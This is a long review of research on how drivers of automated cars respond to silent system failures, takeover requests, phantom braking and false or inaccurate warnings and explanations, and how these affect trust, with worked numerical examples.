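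These passengers never had to drive, so the results apply better to comments about the journey than to warnings. A message about a later arrival can wait 20 seconds for a break in the passenger's task, but a takeover request usually cannot. A monitoring request falls between the two in urgency. If a map shows roadworks two minutes ahead, the car can wait until the driver finishes a scene in her film, as long as she still has time to look up and understand the road.

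Conversation makes the timing harder. Feng imagines a car that asks its driver to pause a film before some roadworks. She glances up and says, "I'm ready," but she may only be complying without having understood the situation. The car could check by asking which lane is open, but answering takes attention she may need for driving, and the roadworks get closer in the meantime. Feng concludes that the car should ask a question only if the answer will improve the driving decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes. The car also needs a plan for an unclear answer or no answer.

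## Reaction time to sudden braking and to failures nobody announced

A car can issue a monitoring request or a takeover request only if its map, sensors or software indicate a problem. In a silent failure, none of them do, so the driver has to notice the problem from the road ahead or the car's movement.

Sudden braking can mean two events. The vehicle ahead may brake while the automated car keeps going, so the driver has to brake. Or the automated car may itself brake hard. If something is in the way, the driver should normally let the car brake, but if the road is clear, she may have to press the accelerator before the vehicle behind hits her.

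### When the vehicle ahead brakes and the car does not

When a system that controls both speed and steering fails to respond to a braking vehicle ahead, drivers brake 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving, according to Paula, Bauder and colleagues in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023). They credit the figure to Young and Stanton's *Back to the future* (2007), which reviewed what was known about drivers' responses in ordinary cars and used a simulator to measure how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked under two levels of automation.

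Neither level was manual driving, so Young and Stanton used data from earlier work for that comparison. They cautiously reported that there "seems to be a striking increase" in reaction time. Part of the increase could come from other differences between the experiments, such as how sharply the vehicle ahead braked, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Later experiments support the direction of this effect. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, report that Bianchi Piccinini and others (2020) found later braking and poorer takeovers in silent failures than in manual driving. They also describe a model by Mole and others (2020) in which the time drivers took to respond to silent failures varied systematically with the driver and the situation. Adding a fixed 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to everyone's reaction time would ignore that variation.

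A German review of 160 sources, which Paula and colleagues summarise, put a manual driver's total braking reaction time at about 0.7 seconds when she expects to brake and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when the event surprises her. The second range is easy to confuse with the delay that automation adds. If that delay is also 1.0 to 1.5 seconds, it roughly doubles a surprised driver's reaction time.

#### Can knowing the limits remove the delay?

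Paula and colleagues also write that drivers who know a system's limits and have experience with it can brake about as fast as in manual driving. This would suggest that advance information can speed up reactions, but the experiment they cite, *Learning from experience* (2014) by Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren, supports only a weaker claim.

In that experiment, 31 people, 21 of whom had used adaptive cruise control before, drove in a simulator where another vehicle cut in front of them. Each person drove without support, with adaptive cruise control, and with adaptive cruise control plus automatic steering. Both the experienced users and the first-time users responded more slowly with support than without it, and adding automatic steering made no difference. The slowdown was significantly smaller among the experienced users.

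Larsson and colleagues conclude that experience teaches drivers both the system's limitations and how to respond to possible hazards, whereas a manual can teach only the limitations. Experience was also not randomly assigned, and people who choose to buy and use cruise control may differ from other drivers in ways that affect how they brake.

*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared how users and non-users of the system reacted when it failed. The 26 participants' understanding of the system affected their reaction, but their trust in it did not. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of trust, but the result is a reason to care more about what drivers believe the car will do than about how much they say they trust it.

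Simulators may exaggerate the delay. In a test of adaptive cruise control on real roads, drivers responded faster to a vehicle cutting in when the system was on. This does not show that the system made them quicker, because they could decide when to use it and may have done so when traffic was easy to follow. But it suggests that drivers who choose when to use the system can avoid some of the harm seen when an experimenter chooses for them.

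### What a second costs

The distance a car covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, a delay of 1.0 to 1.5 seconds adds 33 to 50 metres.

| Speed | Extra distance with a 1.0-second delay | Extra distance with a 1.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 metres | 21 metres |
| 80 km/h | 22 metres | 33 metres |
| 120 km/h | 33 metres | 50 metres |

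Whether a slow reaction causes a crash depends on the gap to the vehicle ahead. Suppose both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard. Their braking distances are the same, so the gap shrinks only by the distance the following vehicle covers before its driver brakes. The following driver avoids a collision if her reaction time is shorter than the gap in seconds.

Take a driver at 120 km/h with a two-second gap, which is 67 metres (the numbers in this example are invented). If she reacts in 1.2 seconds, as she might in manual driving, she stops with 27 metres to spare. If automation adds 1.3 seconds, she reacts after 2.5 seconds and needs 17 metres more than she has. With both vehicles braking at 6 m/s², her speed on impact is

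√(2 × 6 × 16.7) = 14.1 metres a second, or about 51 km/h.

The calculation assumes that her car does nothing until she brakes. If the car's emergency braking worked, it would reduce the impact speed or prevent the crash.

### Drifting out of a bend

Silent failures can also take the car sideways. Paula and colleagues based a simulator experiment on road tests of a Volkswagen and a Tesla, both of which had crossed into the oncoming lane in tight bends. European rules limited the sideways acceleration that such a system may use to 3 m/s². In the simulated bend, which had a radius of 190 metres, a car that keeps to this limit can go no faster than

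√(3 × 190) = 23.9 metres a second, or 86 km/h.

The simulated Level 2 car had driven nearly nine kilometres without a mistake when it reached the bend too fast for its steering limit. It gave no warning until about a third of a second after it crossed the centre line, when an oncoming vehicle was about 140 metres away.

Of the 32 participants, one distrusted the system and was already steering. The other 31 all entered the oncoming lane. On average, they responded as follows:

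| Time after the front wheel touched the centre line | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.35 seconds | The warning appeared |
| 0.37 seconds | The driver's hands began to move |
| 0.81 seconds | The driver began to steer |
| 1.46 seconds | The steering wheel reached its greatest angle |
| 1.91 seconds | The car was back in its own lane |

The warning came too late to help. On average, people's hands began to move 0.02 seconds after it appeared, which is too soon to be a response to it. They all said afterwards that they had noticed the problem from the car's position near the line. Twenty-nine of the 31 had their hands off the wheel, which the system allowed for up to 15 seconds at a time, and they took about 0.44 seconds to put them back.

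Paula and colleagues argue that courts should allow for this. Accident investigators have generally assumed that a surprised driver in an urgent situation needs 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to steer, but their experiment suggests 1.18 to 1.74 seconds. Both ranges include the time spent turning the wheel as well as the time before the driver's first movement. The experiment had no manual drivers for comparison, but an earlier one by Shen and others did. When a crosswind pushed the car out of its lane, drivers took 1.27 seconds to respond with their steering if the car was partly automated, compared with 0.69 seconds if they had been steering themselves.

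Half of Paula's participants had experience of driver assistance and, before the drive, also read a sheet, drawn from the Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, describing the system's limits and how to override it. They travelled 39.8 metres in the oncoming lane, compared with 40.8 metres for those with neither. Experience and information together made no measurable difference, though the design cannot separate their effects.

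These people were attentive and had no other task. Wang and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Louw and others in which drivers doing another task responded more slowly to unannounced lane-keeping failures and left their lane more often.

### Failures with and without clues on the road

Drivers can easily anticipate some failures that the car does not announce. A driver who notices that the lane markings are about to disappear can guess that the automated steering may soon fail, but a software fault on a clear road has no visible sign outside the car.

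Hopkins (2019) tested drivers in a simulator for *Human Automation Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Toronto. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and had better situation awareness when outside clues suggested that a failure might occur. Takeovers were also better with either a takeover request six seconds before the failure or a continuous display of the automation's reliability than with no warning display.

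When drivers could see clues outside the car, they appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the takeover request. This may be because a falling reliability level prompts a driver to look for a reason, and she acts once she finds one on the road. A takeover request six seconds before the failure may come after she could already have seen the problem. Without outside clues, she has nothing to check the falling level against.

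Only the drives without a display tested a truly silent failure, because the car has to predict a failure before it can lower a reliability level or request a takeover in advance. The comparison shows what a driver gains when the car and the road both provide information, and that failures are hardest for her when neither does.

### Watching the obstacle and still crashing

Several explanations for slow reactions assume that drivers were looking elsewhere, had their hands in their laps or did not know the car could fail. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested how drivers react when none of these is true.

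On a test track, people supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly. After about half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits and told the drivers they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders during the drive kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

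Victor and colleagues attribute this to expectation, since the drivers saw the obstacle but thought the car would deal with it. Lu's three participants, who held the wheel and watched pedestrians without braking, were likewise waiting for a takeover request.

Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) likewise report, in *Do you trust me?*, that experiments on Level 2 driving have generally found that some drivers fail to intervene and hit the object, even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, describe both signs as only weakly correlated with a safe takeover, although Level 2 cars routinely check for them.

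#### Why instructions may not be enough

A driver who has learned that the car sometimes misses stationary objects still has to decide whether it has missed the one ahead. She cannot tell at first, because until the car would normally start to brake, it behaves the same way whether or not it has detected the obstacle.

An example with invented numbers shows how little time a driver has when the car fails to brake without warning. The car is travelling at 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres a second, towards a stationary vehicle. It normally brakes for such obstacles at a comfortable 3 m/s², so it would have to start braking 63 metres away. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² can still stop if she starts 24 metres away. The car covers the 39 metres in between in two seconds. If her reaction takes one second, she has about one second to conclude that the car is not going to brake.

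After half an hour in which the car has braked every time it needed to, a driver will find it harder to conclude that it isn't going to brake. She can learn from instructions that it might fail, but her own experience suggests that it will brake this time too. The rule "brake if the car has not slowed down by the time you would have" might help more than a list of limitations, because it gives her a point at which to stop waiting. She would have to follow it even when the car was about to brake anyway, which would make the automation less pleasant to use.

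This experiment is the strongest evidence against relying on instruction alone. The instructions may still have prevented some crashes. Some drivers may have thought a rubbish bag was not worth braking for, so the share of crashes could be lower when every obstacle is a car. But a manufacturer cannot assume that drivers who know the system's limits and watch the road will act in time, since more than a quarter of these drivers did not.

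### When the automated car brakes by itself

If the car brakes for a real obstacle, the driver's best response is usually to do nothing. Britten and colleagues tested whether people would intervene, using a Ford Edge on a test track. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, sat in the driver's seat and believed that automation was doing most of the driving. Researchers had no access to Level 3 cars at the time, so an experimenter sat openly in the back and drove with a second set of controls.

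After about two hours on public roads, the participants moved to the test track. The car was following another at about 45 mph in Level 3 mode when a cardboard box came into view. For some participants, the car braked to a stop about nine metres short of the box; for the others, it swerved around the box. Both manoeuvres were moderate, at about 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²).

Only two of the 34 people whose behaviour the researchers could analyse intervened, one whose car braked and one whose car swerved, and both did so safely. During the manoeuvre, 37 per cent of those whose car braked and 27 per cent of those whose car swerved got ready to intervene by reaching for the steering wheel.

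People intervened more often in earlier simulator studies that Britten and colleagues describe. In one, between 16 and 26 per cent intervened when an automated car braked critically for a vehicle cutting in, and some of these interventions led to collisions. In another, more than half intervened when the car was bringing itself to a safe state. The calmer response on the test track may reflect the gentler braking and the two hours of practice. The experimenter in the back seat may also have mattered, because participants knew that this person could take control in an emergency. Owners of Level 3 cars can't count on that.

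#### Braking for nothing

Phantom braking is emergency braking without an obstacle. Paula and colleagues, who found no earlier research on how drivers respond to it, tested the same 32 people in the same simulator. The Level 2 car was driving on a country road when the vehicle ahead moved into a turning lane. The system mistook that vehicle for an obstacle in the car's path, gave a visual and audible collision warning, and braked at 5 m/s² or more. A truck following behind was visible in the driver's mirror.

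The only way to cancel the braking was to press the accelerator. Seven people did this before the car stopped.

| Response before the car stopped | Experienced, read the information sheet | Inexperienced, no sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 2 | 5 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it | 4 | 5 |
| Pressed the brake | 4 | 3 |
| Did not move the foot | 6 | 3 |

The sheet had explained how to override false braking, but people who had read it did so less often than people who had not. With 16 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading about the correct response helped people carry it out. Paula and colleagues suggest that the readers could not recall the sheet during such a short and surprising event. They recommend practising the response, and 27 of the 32 participants wanted driving schools to provide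 this practice.

Even the seven who succeeded were slow. On average, they took 0.82 seconds to move their right foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the accelerator, and one switched back and forth between the pedals. In those 1.91 seconds, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 100 km/h would slow to about 66 km/h. Seven people are too few for a reliable average, as Paula and colleagues acknowledge.

The driver may also have a good reason to hesitate. The car had just warned her of a crash, and if the warning was right, pressing the accelerator would turn a controlled stop into a collision. It therefore makes sense to look for the obstacle first. A driver trained to press the accelerator by reflex would also cancel justified braking. She would have to be trained to check the road and the mirror before overriding, which takes some of the time she is trying to save.

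In the two experiments on automatic braking and swerving, most people let the car carry on, which was the right choice on the test track but the wrong one in the simulator. The experiments used different cars, braking forces and levels of automation, so the results do not show that people treat justified and unjustified maneuvers identically. But the low rate of intervention on the test track is not enough to show that trust was well calibrated. To show that, the same people would have to leave justified braking alone and override unnecessary braking.

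### Showing what the car sees and where it is heading

The car cannot announce a silent failure, but it can show information that may let the driver work out that something is wrong. If a display draws a box around every pedestrian the car has detected, the car has missed any pedestrian without a box. If the display draws the planned path, a line running through a pedestrian shows that the car is not going to stop or steer around her.

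Wang and colleagues tested both ideas with 48 people in a moving-base simulator. Each person experienced six silent failures in a Level 2 car on city streets. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was initially hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car, and the driver had to infer the danger from the surroundings.

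The study had four groups of 12 people. One group saw no additional information, one saw coloured boxes and labels on detected objects, one saw a green line showing the car's path for the next three to five seconds, and one saw both the boxes and the line. The graphics appeared over the view of the road. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing or the line ran into it. Everyone had practised one silent failure beforehand, so they knew what to look for.

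The two displays had different effects on what people reported after each event:

- People who saw the detected objects rated their situation awareness higher than people with no display, by 0.61 points where the overall average was 5.2.
- People who saw the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher than people with no display, and those who saw both displays about 21 points higher. The overall average was 46.
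- Adding the path to the objects reduced reported awareness compared with showing the objects alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display was too cluttered.

The type of display had no significant effect on whether people took over. The hazard mattered much more. People were more likely to intervene when it was in plain view than when it started out of sight, and they did so about a second earlier. At night they were less likely to intervene, and did so about 0.6 seconds later.

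Wang and colleagues' figures show slightly lower awareness at night, when drivers also took over later. The paper describes a "night-time vigilance effect", in which drivers compensate for the dark with greater awareness, but lower awareness fits better with the later takeovers. The only sign of extra vigilance in the figures is that people were more likely at night to tense the muscles they would need for steering or braking.

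#### The indirect path

Although the displays had no significant direct effect, Wang and colleagues propose that they helped indirectly, by raising awareness, which in turn made a takeover more likely. They estimated this with a path analysis, which splits the effect of a display into two parts:

total effect = (effect of display on awareness × effect of awareness on takeover) + direct effect

For the display of detected objects, the first two numbers were 0.840 and 0.512, and their product is 0.43. The direct effect is the difference that remains between people with and without the display after accounting for awareness. The last column of this table adds the direct effect to the product.

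| Display | Through awareness | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

The numbers are on the model's own scale for the tendency to take over, not percentages. All three indirect effects were statistically significant, but none of the direct effects was. For the detected objects, nearly all of the estimated benefit came through awareness, as Wang and colleagues propose. For the planned path, a negative direct effect cancelled the gain through awareness, leaving a total of about zero. That direct effect is very uncertain (plausible range −1.00 to 0.31), but the table contains no evidence that the path alone helped people take over.

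In a similar analysis of how early people took over, only the detected objects had a significant indirect effect.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that greater awareness leads people to take over. Wang and colleagues assigned people to displays, so a difference in awareness between the groups can be an effect of the display, but they did not assign people to levels of awareness. A careful driver may both notice more and take over more often, whatever display she has. People also rated their awareness after the event. Someone who had just stopped in time might therefore rate hers higher than someone who had driven into a pedestrian, even if both had understood the situation equally well. Wang and colleagues accept that knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings.

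#### What a sample of 48 can show

The experiment had 12 people per display, enough to detect large effects but not smaller ones. Wang and colleagues put its statistical power at 0.43 for a medium-sized effect of the display, so it was more likely than not to miss an effect of that size. The lack of a significant effect on takeovers is therefore weak evidence that the displays do not work. They cite a 2023 experiment by Jung and others in which projecting the planned path on the windscreen did improve responses to silent failures.

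The definition of success was also generous. A participant succeeded by pressing the brake or turning the wheel far enough at any point before the collision, and the simulator then paused. In the 218 events that Wang and colleagues list, people did this 186 times, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. The hazard or a clue to it had been in view for at least eight seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers about 15 metres in 1.1 seconds and needs 12 metres to stop at 8 m/s², so some of the successes with less time to spare might have ended in a crash.

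The displays were also scripted. On a real road, a car may fail to draw boxes around many objects that don't matter, such as a bicycle locked to a fence. A driver who notices missing boxes on every street would probably stop treating them as a sign of danger.

#### Why more trust may be a bad sign

Wang and colleagues regard the increase in trust from displaying the planned path as an advantage, and recommend that designers balance it against the risk of overloading drivers. But people gave their ratings after events in which the car had headed for a pedestrian, a vehicle or roadworks without responding. Their trust in the car should have been low at that point, so if the path display raised it, the display moved them towards overtrust.

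More charitably, people may have been rating the display. A line drawn straight through a pedestrian accurately shows what the car is about to do, and someone may reasonably value a car that reveals its mistakes. Khastgir's participants, who trusted a poor car more after hearing an accurate description of it, may have reasoned the same way.

Another recent experiment suggests that trust ratings depend on more than how well a car drives. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 50 people who each made four short drives in a simulated Level 3 car. In every drive the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and in two of them a message told the driver to brake. The presence or absence of this message influenced trust in that drive more than anything else the researchers varied, even though the car made the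 same mistake each time.

Wang and colleagues asked for ratings only after failures, so their results cannot show whether drivers used the planned path to tell a working car from a failing one.

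## What errors and wrong warnings do to trust

Drivers who know about a weakness can at least recognise it when the car fails. Ebinger and colleagues told their 40 drivers nothing about the system's limits. In the last of three drives, the simulated Level 3 car failed twice without warning. Each time it swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, while the driver was free to watch YouTube on a tablet. Both failures came in the first ten kilometres of a 33-kilometre motorway route for half of the drivers, and in the last 12 kilometres for the rest.

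Trust fell immediately after a failure, by an average of 31 per cent when the failure came early and 35 per cent when it came late. This difference could easily be due to chance. Because the groups were small and people varied a lot, the results are compatible with a late failure reducing trust by up to 19 percentage points more than an early one, or up to 12 points less.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether early or late failures harm trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues attribute this to how researchers measured trust. A questionnaire at the end of a session makes late failures look worse because they are still fresh in people's minds. Adding up ratings made during the session makes early failures look worse because more of the lowered ratings are counted. Suppose a driver's trust is normally 6, falls to 3 after a failure and then climbs back through 4 and 5. An early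 failure lowers her total by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, while the same failure just before the last rating lowers it by only 3.

### Did drivers recalibrate, or forget?

Ebinger and colleagues tracked how trust recovered in the 20 drivers whose car failed early. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, trust was already significantly higher than at the previous rating, and it kept rising over the next two ratings. Trust eventually recovered fully, but drivers' monitoring of the road returned to normal faster.

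This is arguably calibration, because the researchers asked how much people trusted the system "at the moment", and by the end of the drive it had been working properly for about ten minutes. Trust that stayed low after a temporary fault had gone would be undertrust.

But the drivers had no way of knowing that the fault had gone. Two lane departures in 15 minutes amount to eight an hour if nothing changes. The researchers had also said that each drive used a different version of the system, so the two earlier drives offered little reassurance about this one. A driver who ends up trusting the car as much as she did before the swerves has treated them as irrelevant to the next hour. She probably remembers that her car left its lane ten minutes ago, but may have decided, without much evidence, that the problem was over.

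The recovery may also be less complete than it looks. Trust tended to grow during a drive, and these drivers gave their first rating after barely trying the new version. Without the swerves, their trust might have ended well above where it started. Testing this would have required a group with a faultless third drive.

A third swerve near the end of the drive would have been a better test of calibration. Drivers who had learned from the first two should look up and take the wheel sooner, even if their stated trust had recovered. They would still have had to deal with the video, which did not pause by itself. Ebinger and colleagues noticed that this complicated people's reactions, and suggest that in-car entertainment should stop automatically when something goes wrong.

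A car's limits seem to damage trust much less when the car announces them. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people try two versions of a car (*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*). One version handled a work zone, missing lane markings and a sharp curve by itself, while the other issued a takeover request ten seconds before each. People's comfort with the automation mostly stayed level or rose, although the researchers had expected the requests to damage trust. Only one driver's comfort declined for a while. Ratings after the drives did not differ significantly between the versions.

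Comfort is not quite the same as trust, and the researchers asked about it between events, so they could have missed a brief dip. Still, the result fits Kraus and colleagues' finding that forewarned drivers' trust barely changed when the car malfunctioned. A driver who gets a takeover request in time has seen the car do what a Level 3 car should do at its limit, whereas Ebinger's drivers saw the car fail without detecting the failure.

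### Four possible outcomes

The warning can be wrong too. There are four combinations of what the car signals and what happens next.

| | The automation fails | The automation copes |
|---|---|---|
| **The car warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The car does not warn** | Miss | Correct silence |

False alarms and misses affect drivers differently. A driver who repeatedly looks up from her phone for false alarms learns that warnings rarely matter, and she may finish her message before responding to the next one. A miss, when the system fails to warn her of a problem, affects what she does when there is no warning. She had been treating silence as a sign that she could look away, and after a miss she may check the road more often or stop using the system.

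The effects of false alarms and missed hazards can overlap, because a driver may take either error as a sign that the whole system is poor. She also cannot always tell whether the car has made an error. If it asks her to watch the road and then handles a difficult junction, she may mistake a sensible warning for a false alarm. She will not know that it missed a hazard if the hazard moves out of the way while she is reading.

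### Why most warnings can be wrong

A system can be good at telling failures from safe driving and still give mostly false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose the automation fails on one road segment in 1,000. The car flags 90 per cent of the segments where it will fail and 1 per cent of those where it will cope. These numbers are invented, as are the others in this example. Over 100,000 segments:

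- The automation fails on 100. The car warns of 90 and misses 10.
- It copes with 99,900. The car gives a false alarm on 999 of these.

That makes 1,089 warnings, of which 90 come before a failure. As a formula, the chance that a failure follows a warning is

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.083, or about 8 per cent.

The driver gets about 11 false alarms for every correct warning. Each warning is still worth heeding, because the chance of a failure is about one in 12 after a warning, compared with one in 1,000 overall. Without a warning, the chance falls to about one in 9,900. But the driver experiences mostly a long run of warnings after which nothing happens.

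Experiments rarely include a long run of monitoring requests that lead to no takeover request. In Lu's two-stage drive, two of the five monitoring requests (40 per cent) led to one. Participants who were happy to respond at that rate might not be if the rate were 8 per cent.

The result also depends on where the car uses the warning. On a stretch of roadworks where the automation fails on one segment in 50, about 65 per cent of the same detector's warnings would be correct. A manufacturer could therefore make warnings more believable without better sensors by using a map to limit them to places where failures are common, but the car would then give no warning of failures elsewhere.

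### Moving the threshold

A car that estimates its chance of failing needs a threshold above which it warns the driver. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed failures. The table compares three thresholds for the same 100,000 segments.

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Safe segments flagged | Total warnings | Warnings followed by a failure | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
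| Lenient | 98% | 5% | 5,093 | 2% | 2 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8% | 10 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 170 | 41% | 30 |

Going from the lenient setting to the middle one removes about 500 false alarms for each extra miss, but going from the middle setting to the strict one removes only about 45. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A needless monitoring request only requires a glance from the driver, so a lenient threshold may suit it. Takeover requests justify a stricter threshold because a needless one makes her drive, perhaps in heavy traffic.

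These figures count warnings given, but a warning helps only if the driver responds. If drivers with the lenient setting grew tired of the warnings and responded to only two in three, they would act on about 65 of the 98 failures it flags. Drivers with the strict setting who always responded would act on 70. A car that warns of almost everything could therefore protect people less than a more selective one.

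Manufacturers cannot choose a warning threshold from sensor data alone, because they also need to know how fast people's responses weaken as false alarms build up. Measuring this takes long experiments with rare failures. Better sensors are the only change that reduces both false alarms and missed failures.

### An experiment with missing and false alarms

In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues tested missed and false alarms in a moving simulator. Nineteen students each took 16 three-minute drives, each with four hazards, including a pedestrian crossing the road and a slow cyclist. An alarm normally sounded when the car detected a hazard. In some drives all four alarms were missing, and in others the car added one false alarm, either before the first hazard or between the third and fourth. Participants pressed buttons on the steering wheel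 to raise or lower their trust on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Alarms | Average trust |
|---|---|
| All four correct | 3.51 |
| One late false alarm | 3.44 |
| One early false alarm | 3.29 |
| All four missing | 3.18 |

Trust was significantly lower with no alarms than with all alarms or with one late false alarm. The drives contained four misses but only one false alarm, so this result doesn't show that misses damage trust more than false alarms do. The early false alarm lowered average trust by 0.22 points, compared with 0.08 points per miss, though the false alarm's effect was not statistically significant. A fair comparison would need equal numbers of each error.

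The moment-by-moment ratings were also mixed. Within ten seconds of an early false alarm, trust fell in 17 of 76 drives and rose in 11. After a late one, it fell in 21 of 75 and rose in 17. In both cases, participants left their rating unchanged in about half of the drives or more. Some of the increases may have been unrelated to the alarm, because trust also tended to rise during quiet stretches. Others may have come from people who took the sound as a sign that the car was alert.

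The experiment by Sheng and colleagues supports the idea that trust falls when the car fails to give an alarm, but it doesn't show how false alarms affect drivers' responses. They measured trust and bodily signals, not how quickly people responded to the next genuine alarm. One false alarm in three minutes is also far too few to show whether people learn to ignore warnings.

### A correct request with wrong details

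A timely warning can still contain false information. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested this with 30 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. A small humanoid robot described events such as fog or roadworks and asked the driver to take over. Half of the drivers received only accurate information, while the other half were told three things about an event, one of which was wrong.

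The drivers agreed less strongly that the system was accurate than drivers who had received accurate information, giving it 4.87 out of 7 compared with 5.73. Their stated trust was not significantly lower, but they took longer to switch off the automation, averaging 2.45 seconds after the spoken request ended compared with 1.54 seconds for the other group. At 130 km/h, the fastest speed limit on the route, a car travels 33 metres in the extra 0.91 seconds.

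Taylor and colleagues think the slower drivers were checking what the robot had told them against the road. This is a sensible way to treat an unreliable source, but it takes time when the driver has little of it. A trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this delay.

Wrong information also made people slightly more likely to refuse a request, but only in drives where the robot gave a short message and waited for the driver to ask for more. When it gave the reasons straight away, drivers obeyed the unreliable robot as often as the reliable one. Taylor and colleagues worry that explanations make an unreliable system persuasive. The evidence for this is thin, because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests in the whole experiment. Everyone also got the fuller explanations in the first drive and the short messages in the second, so experience may account for some of the difference.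 Refusing was also safe, because the car then avoided the obstacle by itself.

### Wrong explanations of good driving

People also use a car's explanations to judge how well it drives. In an online study, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025, *What Did My Car Say?*) showed 232 people videos of a simulated automated car that always drove correctly. Each person watched nine situations in three versions. In one version, the car accurately explained what it was doing and why, as in "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." In another, it gave the wrong reason, calling the pedestrian a cyclist. In the third, it also misstated its action, saying it was merging right when it was slowing down.

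| | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People disliked wrong explanations. They also had less confidence in the car's driving, although the car drove the same way in all three versions. Their confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash.

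This loss of confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, but it can be reasonable, even after a good manoeuvre. Passengers cannot inspect the software, and a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified her, which could affect how it drives next time. Losing confidence is unreasonable only if separate software writes the explanations and the driving system identified the pedestrian correctly. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for driving and explaining, so that a faulty explanation doesn't discredit good driving, but they add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

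People saw the same situation three times with different explanations, which probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be in traffic. Their trust in automated cars in general was about the same before and after the experiment, though they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well afterwards.

### Vague explanations that hide errors

A car could avoid many visible mistakes by being less specific. If it announces a "vehicle" ahead, nobody will notice that it has mistaken a car for a van. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested how the specificity of a car's explanations affects passengers. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets took three rides of about four minutes in a simulated Level 4 car, which drove safely throughout.

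In one ride the explanations used vague terms, such as "road users" for pedestrians and "traffic signs" for traffic lights of any colour. In the other two rides the explanations were specific, which exposed errors in what the car had recognised. One of 22 explanations was wrong in the first of these two, and 12 of 24 were wrong in the second. Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and pressed a button when the car made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

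| | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Average button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride where specific explanations revealed many errors than on either of the other rides. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking whether the car was making the right decision.

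The paper's abstract links vague explanations that hid errors to lower feelings of safety, but its results do not support this. Passengers felt almost equally safe with vague explanations and with specific ones that were nearly always right. This is worrying for trust calibration because passengers could not tell how many errors the vague wording might have hidden.

It is harder to decide whether the anxious passengers trusted the car too little. Omeiza and colleagues made sure the errors didn't affect the driving, so the passengers were in no danger. But the passengers didn't know this, and a car that misidentifies half of what it mentions deserves some suspicion. They also had no way to act on their concern, whereas a driver at Level 3 could at least watch the road.

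The errors also differed in importance. An automated vehicle that confuses vans with cars will normally brake for either, but one that classifies a green light as switched off may be wrong about who has to stop. The label "vehicle" can cover both vans and cars because the driver doesn't need the distinction, but calling a red light a "traffic sign" hides something she could check and might have to act on.

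### General warnings and visible errors

Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust*, found little sign that telling people automated cars are risky softens the shock when one makes a mistake. Some of the 70 participants received information stressing the risks of self-driving cars, including a higher accident rate than for human drivers. Others learned about the safety benefits, and a third group received no information. Everyone then watched recordings of two real rides. One went smoothly. In the other, the car could not get through a construction zone, received wrong guidance from its remote support team and did not clearly explain the problem.

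The information strongly affected trust before the rides. After them, its effect was no longer significant, while the errors had a large one.

| Information beforehand | Trust after the smooth ride (1–7) | Trust after the ride with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed the risks | 5.12 | 3.22 | 1.90 |
| Stressed the benefits | 5.35 | 3.49 | 1.86 |
| None | 5.18 | 3.39 | 1.79 |

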